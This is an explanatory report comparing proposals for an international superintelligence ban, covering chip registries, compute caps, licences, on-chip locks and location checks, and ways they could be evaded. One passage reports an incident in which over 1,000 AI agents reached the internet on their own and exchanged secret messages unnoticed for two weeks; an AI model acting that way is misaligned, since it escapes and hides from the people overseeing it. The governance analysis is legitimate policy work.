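# Chip registries and monitored data centers in proposals for an international superintelligence ban

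## Why proposals to stop superintelligence begin with counting chips

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree to ban it, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. Some of them have written out how such an agreement would work. Their plans differ in many ways, but all depend on finding out where the world's AI chips (processors specialized for training or running AI models) are and what the owners are doing with them.

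*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would require licences for large training runs and data centers. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would track the computing that goes into AI systems and build locks into the chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training above a set size and gather all but the smallest clusters of chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* is a shorter version. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would slow development instead of halting it, using a chip registry, which is a maintained record of how many AI chips there are, what type they are, where they are and who holds them.

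### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of a finished model, so it also counts as training. Inference is the use of a model after training, such as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a room full of them looks much the same in either case.

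Compute is the computing power that both activities consume. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites typical figures from regulatory proposals of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling for a single run.

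Chips differ in speed, so analysts express their combined computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a well-known model that does about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, but this rarely changes the result, because most chips roughly double their speed when the precision halves, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same. These calculations use the manufacturers' specifications, and chips in real use fall short of those speeds by varying amounts.

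Take 1,000 H100s and run them for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

1,000 chips × 990 trillion FLOP/s × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is the theoretical maximum. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If these chips manage 40 percent of their peak, the run comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which MIRI's draft prohibits all training. A hundred chips would reach the same total in 300 days. A patient violator with a small cluster can therefore get around a limit on the size of runs unless the limit on the number of chips is strict. MIRI's draft has both limits, and sets the one for clusters at 16 H100-equivalents.

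Al Ramiah and colleagues give a practical reason for limiting compute, even though the worry is about what a model can do. Training compute is a key determinant of a model's capabilities, it is quantifiable, and regulators can act on it before the model exists. Tests for dangerous abilities come later and can miss failures that no one thought to test for. The researchers report that the compute used to train top models has grown about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. They concede that better methods steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed ceiling goes out of date.

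### Why chips and not code

Building an AI model takes compute, software, data and people, and the last three are hard to track. Code can be copied in seconds, anyone can download a large part of the web as training data, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs or countries. MIRI focuses on hardware because it considers software considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons.

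Chips are expensive physical objects. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including the building. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the rest of a data center uses about as much power as the chips do, so a site with 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts. Building a site that size takes deliberate planning, and a utility company would notice it.

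The supply chain is even more concentrated. A handful of companies design AI chips, and Nvidia's chips provide over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use. Most of these companies own no factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly type that three companies make (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) and that TSMC joins to the processor in the final package. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the 165-ton extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest features on silicon.

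Most of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC's plants before they are distributed, which is close to ideal for counting them. Huawei's Ascend chips, roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025, are the one large exception. US export controls cut the Chinese company off from TSMC, and it now makes them through a separate supply chain. A registry that recorded chips only as they left TSMC would miss them, and China would have to agree to register chips from Huawei's supply chain as well.

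Chips are also tracked much less closely than the supply chain would allow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total compute. Even analysts who study the trade closely cannot say which side of the border more than a million H100-equivalents are on. A working registry would narrow the range of estimates a great deal, though smugglers would have every reason to keep chips out of it.

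### From a directory of owners to a compute cap

The idea of counting chips is older than the plans to stop superintelligence. In 2020 researchers from OpenAI pointed out that a chip can do only a finite, known number of operations per second, and that manufacturers have to make each one from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, written by an Anthropic employee in a private capacity, quoted that line and was among the early public calls for a chip registry. Manufacturers already put unique numbers on their chips, and fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could produce the advanced ones. A registry would record each chip's number and owner, any change of ownership, and whether the chip had been damaged or retired. The essay cited the existing registers for fissile material, company shares and cars as precedents.

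Beyond tracking who owned chips, the essay proposed that anyone with a large number of them register training runs in advance. For checking these declarations, it drew on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, in which chips would occasionally store snapshots of their computations. A regulator could compare the snapshots with the declared run without seeing the developer's most sensitive secrets.

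Later proposals for a directory of chip owners dealt with difficult cases. Many AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, so a list of owners omits many users. Some graphics cards that can train a model are in gaming computers, and few people want gamers to have to register. One suggestion was a refundable deposit of perhaps 5 percent of the purchase price, which would give owners a reason to keep their entries current.

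The *Asterisk* essay was concerned with safety standards for the few companies able to afford the largest projects, not with a ban. A draft treaty from the same year would have prohibited civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide and required regulation from 10²¹. States would have reported the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and met every year to revise the thresholds. MIRI's draft, two years later, has the same 10²⁴ ceiling.

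A ban requires a more complete record of chips than safety standards do. A thousand missing chips hardly matter if the aim is to make the biggest developers follow safety rules, but under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, someone could use them to exceed the limit in about a month.

### The size of the count in late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate in Epoch AI's summary of trends is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that ceiling. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If the largest runs have kept to that pace, they would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation, since the leading developers seldom publish the figure.

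The world's stock of AI chips is also known only by estimate, and it is growing quickly. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. It found that the stock had tripled within the year, which implies sales of around 13 million in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year.

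*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that, as of July, more than 60 giant sites had capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents, which is similar in size to the previous estimate. The 44 million figure is probably a bit high for July, because the 60 sites include some still under construction.

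Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A registry could cover most of the stock by getting those five firms to disclose their holdings. The remainder would be harder to cover, and it is growing quickly, as is the rest of the market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page records that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in a single quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

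### Four jobs under one name

"Chip tracking" can mean four separate things, and a plan may include some and leave out others.

The most modest measure in these proposals is a registry of chips. A registry doesn't stop anyone by itself, but a government can use it to find out whom to ask about the chips.

Enforcing a cap means using a chip registry, or the chips themselves, to keep training below a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the options to tax collection. Some measures work in advance, as when an employer withholds tax from wages. These include requiring a data center to hold a licence before it buys chips, or building a limit on computation into the chip. Other measures, such as fines and the seizure of chips, work afterwards, like a bill for back taxes.

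Checking how chips are used is a separate problem from counting them, because the same chips can do both training and inference. Suppose an operator has declared 50,000 chips and says they are answering customers' questions. The registry entry would be correct even if the chips were training a forbidden model. Someone has to examine the workload, either through stored snapshots of the kind Shavit suggested or through on-site inspections. MIRI's draft would also let the international body limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need fast ones, and would shut down a facility if nobody could verify what its chips were doing.

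A registry also helps expose hidden sites, mainly by revealing how many chips are unaccounted for. If manufacturers report a million chips shipped and owners declare 980,000, then 20,000 are missing. The difference shows that something is wrong but not where to look. At the rate in the earlier example, 20,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half.

Finding undeclared chips by subtracting registered ones from the total requires very accurate counts. Ordinary bookkeeping errors of one percent in a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents could hide 500,000 of them, more than the 386,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024. MIRI's draft therefore supplements the chip records with short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers and the two governments' own intelligence services.

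Outside observers can already locate much of the world's AI compute without a treaty. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the global total. Most of the remaining 56 percent is presumably used for ordinary business in smaller, unmapped buildings, and inspectors looking for a secret cluster would have to start there.

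## A Narrow Path: licences for large training runs and data centers

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan deals mostly with the companies that train large models and the data centers that supply their computing power, which are easy to find. Both would need government permission to operate above a certain size.

ControlAI's plan for solving the problem of extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years has three phases. Phase 0 covers laws and institutions that individual countries could adopt immediately. If governments implement these correctly, ControlAI expects that nobody will develop superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to prevent rivalry between states or a rogue project from undermining the national rules. In Phase 2, once the danger is contained, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that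 people can control.

Some of the Phase 0 rules apply to AI systems of any size. They would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can escape their developers' environment, and AIs whose behavior nobody can predict or keep within bounds. A list of chips would do little to enforce these bans, because a developer could break them with modest hardware. Their scope is also uncertain. When a reader objected that the ban on AIs improving AIs was too onerous, a member of the ControlAI team replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a programmer. Another reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is produced that way.

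The licences depend on amounts of compute, so this is the part of the plan that needs to know about chips.

### Three licences

ControlAI condensed the licensing system into a short brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence before starting any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The application would have to include a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including how the developer would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. About 3,200 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, as in the earlier example, would reach that threshold in 90 days. Training Grok 4 took around 50 times as much computation.

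A Narrow Path would require cloud companies and data centers to get a compute licence if their hardware can do more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is about 100 H100s, which would have cost $3.4 million at the 2022 price, so the rule would cover universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest ones. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and follow know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, which require a business to check who its clients are before serving them.

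The application licence is for companies that build products on a model that already has a training licence. It is meant to catch modifications that make an approved model more dangerous. Approval is automatic when a product adds no significant new capability. ControlAI's version of the brief for the United States would also require applicants to declare the product's purpose and sector. Otherwise, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow use.

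The threshold for data centers is much stricter than the one for training runs. A site with 100 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so any site that could do a licensable run in a reasonable time needs a compute licence, and its operator has to identify its customers. A developer could get around this by spreading a run over 30 or more sites, each just below the limit. The run would still need a training licence, but no data center involved would have to track its chips or ask who was renting them. Slow connections between distant sites would make such a run harder but not impossible.

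A national AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and would have to revise them as methods improve. It could also order the shutdown of a model or application. ControlAI made the same point about revising thresholds in an earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), which recommended a worldwide moratorium on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and left an international body to update the figure.

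The later plan is more permissive. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it regulates AI above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and bans it above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The threshold for a ban has therefore risen a thousandfold since 2023, although better methods are a reason to lower it. Runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which the moratorium would have stopped, would be legal with a licence.

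If the largest training runs have grown as fast as the trend implies, they are now several times larger than even the higher threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit on computing speed is stricter, since 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is only about 10,000 H100s. The 60 or so giant data centers that Epoch AI counted in July average close to 200,000 H100-equivalents each. If the limit applies to a whole site, a data center of that size is about 20 times over it, and its owner would have to break it up, switch most of it off or get an exemption.

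### Who holds the switch

Under the plan, the regulator could impose fines, stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

In an emergency, the regulator would call on the compute provider or the developer to shut the model down, and would not necessarily be able to do so itself. A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that companies might be slow to comply because a shutdown would be costly and painful for them. The reader suggested giving the regulator the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly. On a second reading, the reader concluded that company shutdowns were a stopgap until on-chip controls (security features that can limit a chip's use or switch it off) became widespread. The objection still applies until then, and most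 chips now in service were not built with such controls in mind.

### Inspections and the chips already in circulation

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and recorded which enforcement measures each includes. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the eight, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table shows how they classify the measures in *A Narrow Path*, alongside measures that appear in at least one of the other seven proposals.

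| Purpose | In *A Narrow Path* | Only in other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping forbidden use of known chips | On-site inspectors, approval before training, licences, customer checks, kill switches | Cameras, short-notice inspections, gathering chips into monitored sites |
| Keeping track of new chips | Registry of chip locations, reports on compute use | Records of chip production, inspection of chip factories, export controls |
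| Finding hidden chips | Satellites, aircraft, monitoring of power use | Protection for whistleblowers, human sources, signals intelligence |

The plan has a chip registry but no independent way to check whether it is complete. *A Narrow Path* would collect the number of chips that owners declare but, by this classification, not the number that manufacturers ship, so nobody could compare the two. Someone who bought smuggled chips and never applied for a licence would not be in the registry, and regulators would see no discrepancy in the totals.

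The remaining option is satellite search. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the size at which the plan's ban begins. At the same ratio, the 3,200 H100s that could do a licensable run in three months would draw about 3 megawatts, and satellites might miss them. The plan also has no short-notice inspections to follow up if an analyst spots a suspicious building.

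The comparison may make the plan look weaker than it would be inside a country. National regulators can usually enter a business and examine its records, and ControlAI may have assumed they would have these powers. But such powers are of little use to a foreign government. On-site inspectors could report on a declared data center in Guizhou. If Washington suspected an undeclared one, however, it could not demand a short-notice inspection and would have to rely on what a Chinese regulator told it.

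### States that stay out

Phase 1 would create an oversight commission to hold member states to common limits on compute, and a joint laboratory called GUARD where they would pool advanced research. One reader of the plan likened it to a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors. The arrangement is appealing because no government needs to race if the only project allowed to go further is one it belongs to. It also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that has given up its own program depends on the others having no secret one.

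*A Narrow Path* has few ways to pressure a country that refuses to join. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the plan includes no export controls on AI chips or the machines that make them, and no restriction on renting cloud computing to non-members. MIRI's draft includes all three. By their classification, a country could stay outside the *Narrow Path* system and keep buying the chips.

A Narrow Path puts national rules first, so the first countries to adopt them would restrain their own companies while companies elsewhere carried on. It waits until Phase 1 to address the risk that a state will defect, by which time the early adopters may have lost patience.

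### The problem of an independent regulator in China

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In 2025, a critic writing for a policy hackathon that ControlAI co-hosted concluded that China's political system could not meet this requirement. Chinese regulators work under pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies those governments support. The critic imagined a gradual failure in which a regulator under-reports one training run, then accepts a doctored test, until a laboratory is on its way to superintelligence with the regulator unaware or complicit.

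The critic's examples include failed attempts to regulate the electricity sector independently in the early 2000s and the halting of Ant Group's share sale in 2020. Chinese regulators stopped that sale, one of the largest in history, days before it was due to take place, which shows that the government could stop a training run if it wanted to. But the regulators would act only when the leadership wanted them to, and a treaty partner needs them to act even against the leadership's wishes.

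Local officials are another difficulty because they would do much of the daily enforcement, and their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. A data center that brings jobs and prestige to a poor province would give officials similar reasons to ignore violations, and faked checks on cloud customers are harder to notice than polluted air.

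The critic did not conclude that a treaty with China was hopeless. China's civil nuclear industry works under regulators that sit inside Party-led ministries, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visit its sites. The critic proposed that ControlAI drop the demand for independence and ask instead for competence, transparency and outside verification. This seems right, but the plan would then have to let outsiders in at short notice, because it could no longer rely on independent regulators to look into suspicious sites. *A Narrow Path* has on-site inspectors but no short-notice inspections. The air pollution case supports the point, since it took people from outside the province to get honest figures.

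The critic also argued that China has a reason to cooperate now because it still depends on foreign suppliers for much of its best hardware, but that this reason will weaken as Huawei and its suppliers improve. The critic therefore wanted the treaty to include incentives from the start, such as sanctions for defectors and, for members, access to advanced chips with on-chip controls and senior roles in GUARD. The United States already has little reason to join, because it loses little by staying out.

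In its general brief for governments, ControlAI asks for independent national regulators and makes no separate provision for one-party states. For the United States, it prefers an agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the agency. But ControlAI says Congress might reasonably leave the agency inside a government department. If ControlAI can accept a less independent regulator in the United States, it is hard to see why the system should depend on an independent one in China.

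### The superintelligence bills of 2026

The idea of a legal ban has moved into national politics since ControlAI published its plan. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would prohibit superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the American bill on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

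According to a summary from Sanders's office, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. *A Narrow Path* has the same penalty.

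The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than this report does. Its definition would cover any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Leading models already match people on many tasks, so a court might have to decide soon after the ban took effect whether it covered products already on sale.

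Neither the summary nor the press release that announced the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a compute threshold or a duty to register chips or admit inspectors. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the requirement closest to ControlAI's training licence, under which companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. The article also describes a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions.

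A department with just these powers would know only about companies that filed plans. To find the others, it would need another source of information, most obviously records of large chip purchases. The department might be able to demand these records under its power to write safety rules, but the sponsors have not made that part of their case. Their definitions depend on what a system can do, which nobody can test when its chips have only been ordered.

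The sponsors were concerned about other failures. In the press release, Sanders's office cited an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI is one of the best-known AI companies in the world, and even a perfect chip registry would not have helped, because someone would have had to monitor what the chips were doing.

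### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

The bill would direct the US government to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and would also use allied coordination and export controls. The export controls would be a way to pressure outsiders, which Koopmanschap and Barten did not find in *A Narrow Path*. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act.

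The bill came out during the week of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders urged President Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. The day before the bill came out, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He called the technology a race that the United States was winning over China "by a lot" and intended to keep winning. Roll Call quoted him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

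A government that holds this view has no obvious reason to accept the compute limits of Phase 1, and its rivals have no obvious reason to believe it would comply. The critic of *A Narrow Path* similarly warned a year earlier that the United States and its leading laboratories might be a bigger obstacle to agreement than China.

Some people in Washington supported a narrower deal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, declined to endorse the Sanders bill and said a more measured approach was necessary, though he had called earlier that month for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", but not for a ban on superintelligence.

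## Keep the Future Human: compute accounting and locks built into chips

*A Narrow Path* depends on companies applying for licences, so someone who buys smuggled chips and never applies can escape notice. Anthony Aguirre instead proposed enforcing a limit with chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run, so a missing chip would soon be useless to whoever had it.

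In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it matches or exceeds the best humans, and "superintelligence" when it is highly superhuman. Because his definition requires autonomy, a system that beat people at every cognitive task but could only answer questions might fall outside it.

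His plan has four parts. Governments would count the compute that goes into AI models and set two caps on it. Developers of AGI would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for the harm their systems did even if nobody could prove negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a model stayed below the caps by a factor of at least ten. Regulators would sort models into five tiers of risk, with requirements ranging from none to a ban, and any model above either cap would go into the banned tier.

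Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but he expects it to take more political will than his own plan.

### What counts toward a model's total

The usual measure of a model's size is the compute its developer used to train it. Aguirre's measure also includes the compute used to produce the training material.

*Keep the Future Human* starts from what it calls the compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, the graph is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It covers running the model, training it and preparing the data. If some of the data came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on. Tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the material. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

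A model's training compute is all the computation in its graph, including data preparation and fine-tuning. An answer's output compute is the training compute of every model involved plus the computation that produced the answer.

Aguirre counts the compute used to train earlier models because developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. If only the last run counted, a company could train a series of models on one another's output and keep gaining ability without exceeding the limit.

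Suppose a developer trains model A on text written by people. Model A then writes a huge set of practice problems with solutions, and the developer trains a smaller model, B, on those problems and some more human text.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training A | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Running A to write the practice problems | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Training B | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training compute of B under Aguirre's rules | 6.7 × 10²⁶ |

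B took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual measure. Aguirre's total is about 33 times as large, but still under his cap of 10²⁷. Suppose another company wants to train model C on text generated by B and by an unrelated model, D, whose training compute was 4 × 10²⁶. C's total would be 1.07 × 10²⁷ before its own training began, so the company could not legally train it, however short the run. If C learned from A and B instead, A's training would count only once, because the graph is a set of computations that already includes A's.

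The total depends heavily on what counts as a "significant" human change. If B's developer hired people to rework the practice problems, A might drop out of the graph, which would reduce B's total from 6.7 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵. Many ordinary web pages now contain text written by chatbots, and under a strict reading of the definition, a model trained on those pages would inherit the compute of every chatbot that contributed to them. The compute of an AI assistant that wrote training code could count as well.

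Compute used for failed experiments mostly doesn't count toward the total. If a developer trains several models and a person picks one, the compute for the rejected models is excluded. The exemption applies only when a person chooses, so a lab that let software choose would apparently have to count the compute for every model.

Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to settle the details. Developers would report on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually each model output would carry a cryptographically certified total. An estimate can be useful despite some vagueness. Certification is harder because chips can prove how many operations they performed, but not whether a person significantly changed a text.

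### The caps on total compute and on speed

Aguirre proposes initial caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate of computation while a model runs. Governments could adjust both.

The cap on total compute covers running a model as well as training it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have 10²⁵ FLOP left for any one task. That is far more than a short answer needs, but 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would use it up in about a month. The cap could therefore stop a large group of AI agents from working on a single problem for longer than that.

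When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. Today's largest runs are probably several times over the cap. The banned tier covers using a model as well as training it, so governments that adopted the cap today might have to order companies to withdraw products already on sale.

Aguirre proposes the speed cap because he worries about AI that runs too fast for people to control, as well as AI that is too capable. The cap equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or half of an average giant data center. It limits how fast an AI system runs, whereas *A Narrow Path* limits the speed of the hardware. Aguirre calculates an AI system's speed by dividing the compute used to produce an output by the time since the previous output.

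It isn't clear how the cap applies to a popular chatbot. Suppose one runs on 200,000 H100s and answers many thousands of people at once. Each conversation is far below the cap, but Aguirre approximates the compute rate of a steadily running model as the speed of the whole cluster, which would put the service at about twice the cap. Separate conversations with strangers are much less worrying than the same number of copies working together on one project. He describes the limit as applying to a system of connected networks and software, which suggests that copies should count together if they exchange information. A regulator applying that rule would need to know how the copies communicate as well as how much compute they use.

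### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of how governments could put the caps in place, the US executive branch would first cite national security and ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would go to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Taken literally, the part about chips would reach few foreign companies, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. Many more chips are designed in the United States than made there. The US government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

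Within about a year, *Keep the Future Human* would require companies operating in the United States to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, included a similar rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. AI chip makers would have to meet requirements for the chips and the software that drives them. Any cluster with fast connections and a speed of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would receive data on the chips' activity and requests for more compute.

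The threshold for needing permission is ten times the compute licence threshold in *A Narrow Path*, but it fits Aguirre's cap. A cluster of 900 H100s would need almost 90 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching it within a year would require linking about a hundred clusters of that size.

The next step is an agreement between the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chipmaking. It would create an agency modeled on the IAEA, and each member would impose requirements on its own chipmakers at least as strict as the American ones. Members could get technical help, and they would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out. Eventually the chips would report their use directly to the agency as well as to the domestic custodian. The agency could lower the caps as methods improved, or raise them if researchers found a way to guarantee safety.

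Aguirre argues that the system needs little surveillance. A few large companies would do most of the work, and the governor would receive usage data but not anyone's models or training data. He concedes that at the national level the system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", and he expects objections over privacy.

By default, the company that sold the chips would be the governor, which would put Nvidia in control of most of the world's AI compute. China has little reason to accept that. It could put its own locks into Huawei's Ascend chips, but then Washington would worry that Beijing could secretly unlock them. Each side would want to examine the other's chip designs, which are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

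### How the locks would work

Every chip would contain a secret number, called a private key, that nobody can read out. The chip would use the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key could check which chip a message came from. The chip could also check signatures to distinguish real instructions from forged ones. Phones already use similar hardware to accept only approved software and to make themselves unusable if stolen.

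Location checks use the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there could not reply in time, however good its connection. A late reply does not show that the chip is far away, because networks add delays. The check can show roughly which region a chip is in, which is often enough to catch smuggling, but it cannot distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across town.

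A chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so the list limits the size of a run. If 256 H100s could connect only to one another, they would need about 3 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 300 years to reach 10²⁷. An owner might get around this by passing data between groups over ordinary network cables, which are much slower, so the control would weaken if researchers found good ways to train over slow connections.

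The plan relies on expiring licences to make stolen chips useless. The governor allows a chip a fixed amount of computation, after which it stops until it receives a new signed licence. With an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, an H100 at full speed would run for about 12 days. A thousand of them could still do 10²⁴ FLOP between renewals, as much as MIRI's draft would allow for an entire training run, so a strict system would need smaller allowances. If they were very small, though, a network fault could halt legitimate work within hours.

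A licence limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. To verify what was computed, Aguirre suggests attested training, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic proof that particular code, data and compute went into a model. A proof of one run doesn't rule out a second, secret run. Combining proofs with licences could, because a regulator could compare the total compute covered by the proofs with the total the governor allowed.

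Aguirre mentions in a footnote that a chip could require signatures from several governors out of a larger group, instead of from just one. If it needed three signatures out of five, no single government could shut down another's chips, and no two could keep them running. If it needed two out of two, either government could shut them down. Plan A relies on switches that give two states this power over each other's chips.

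### How secure the locks would be

The plan works only if chip owners can't break the locks, and Aguirre is confident that they can't. He thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of the locks, and points out that Apple can remotely lock a lost device and that IBM and Intel sell processors with extra capacity they can unlock later.

These examples involve much weaker opponents than a superintelligence ban would. A phone thief wants to resell the phone quickly, and a company that cheats Intel gets a slightly faster server. A government with a secret AI program could spend months taking a chip apart in its own laboratory, and it would gain far more if it succeeded. If it extracted the private key, an ordinary computer in an approved location could answer the location checks while the chip ran somewhere else.

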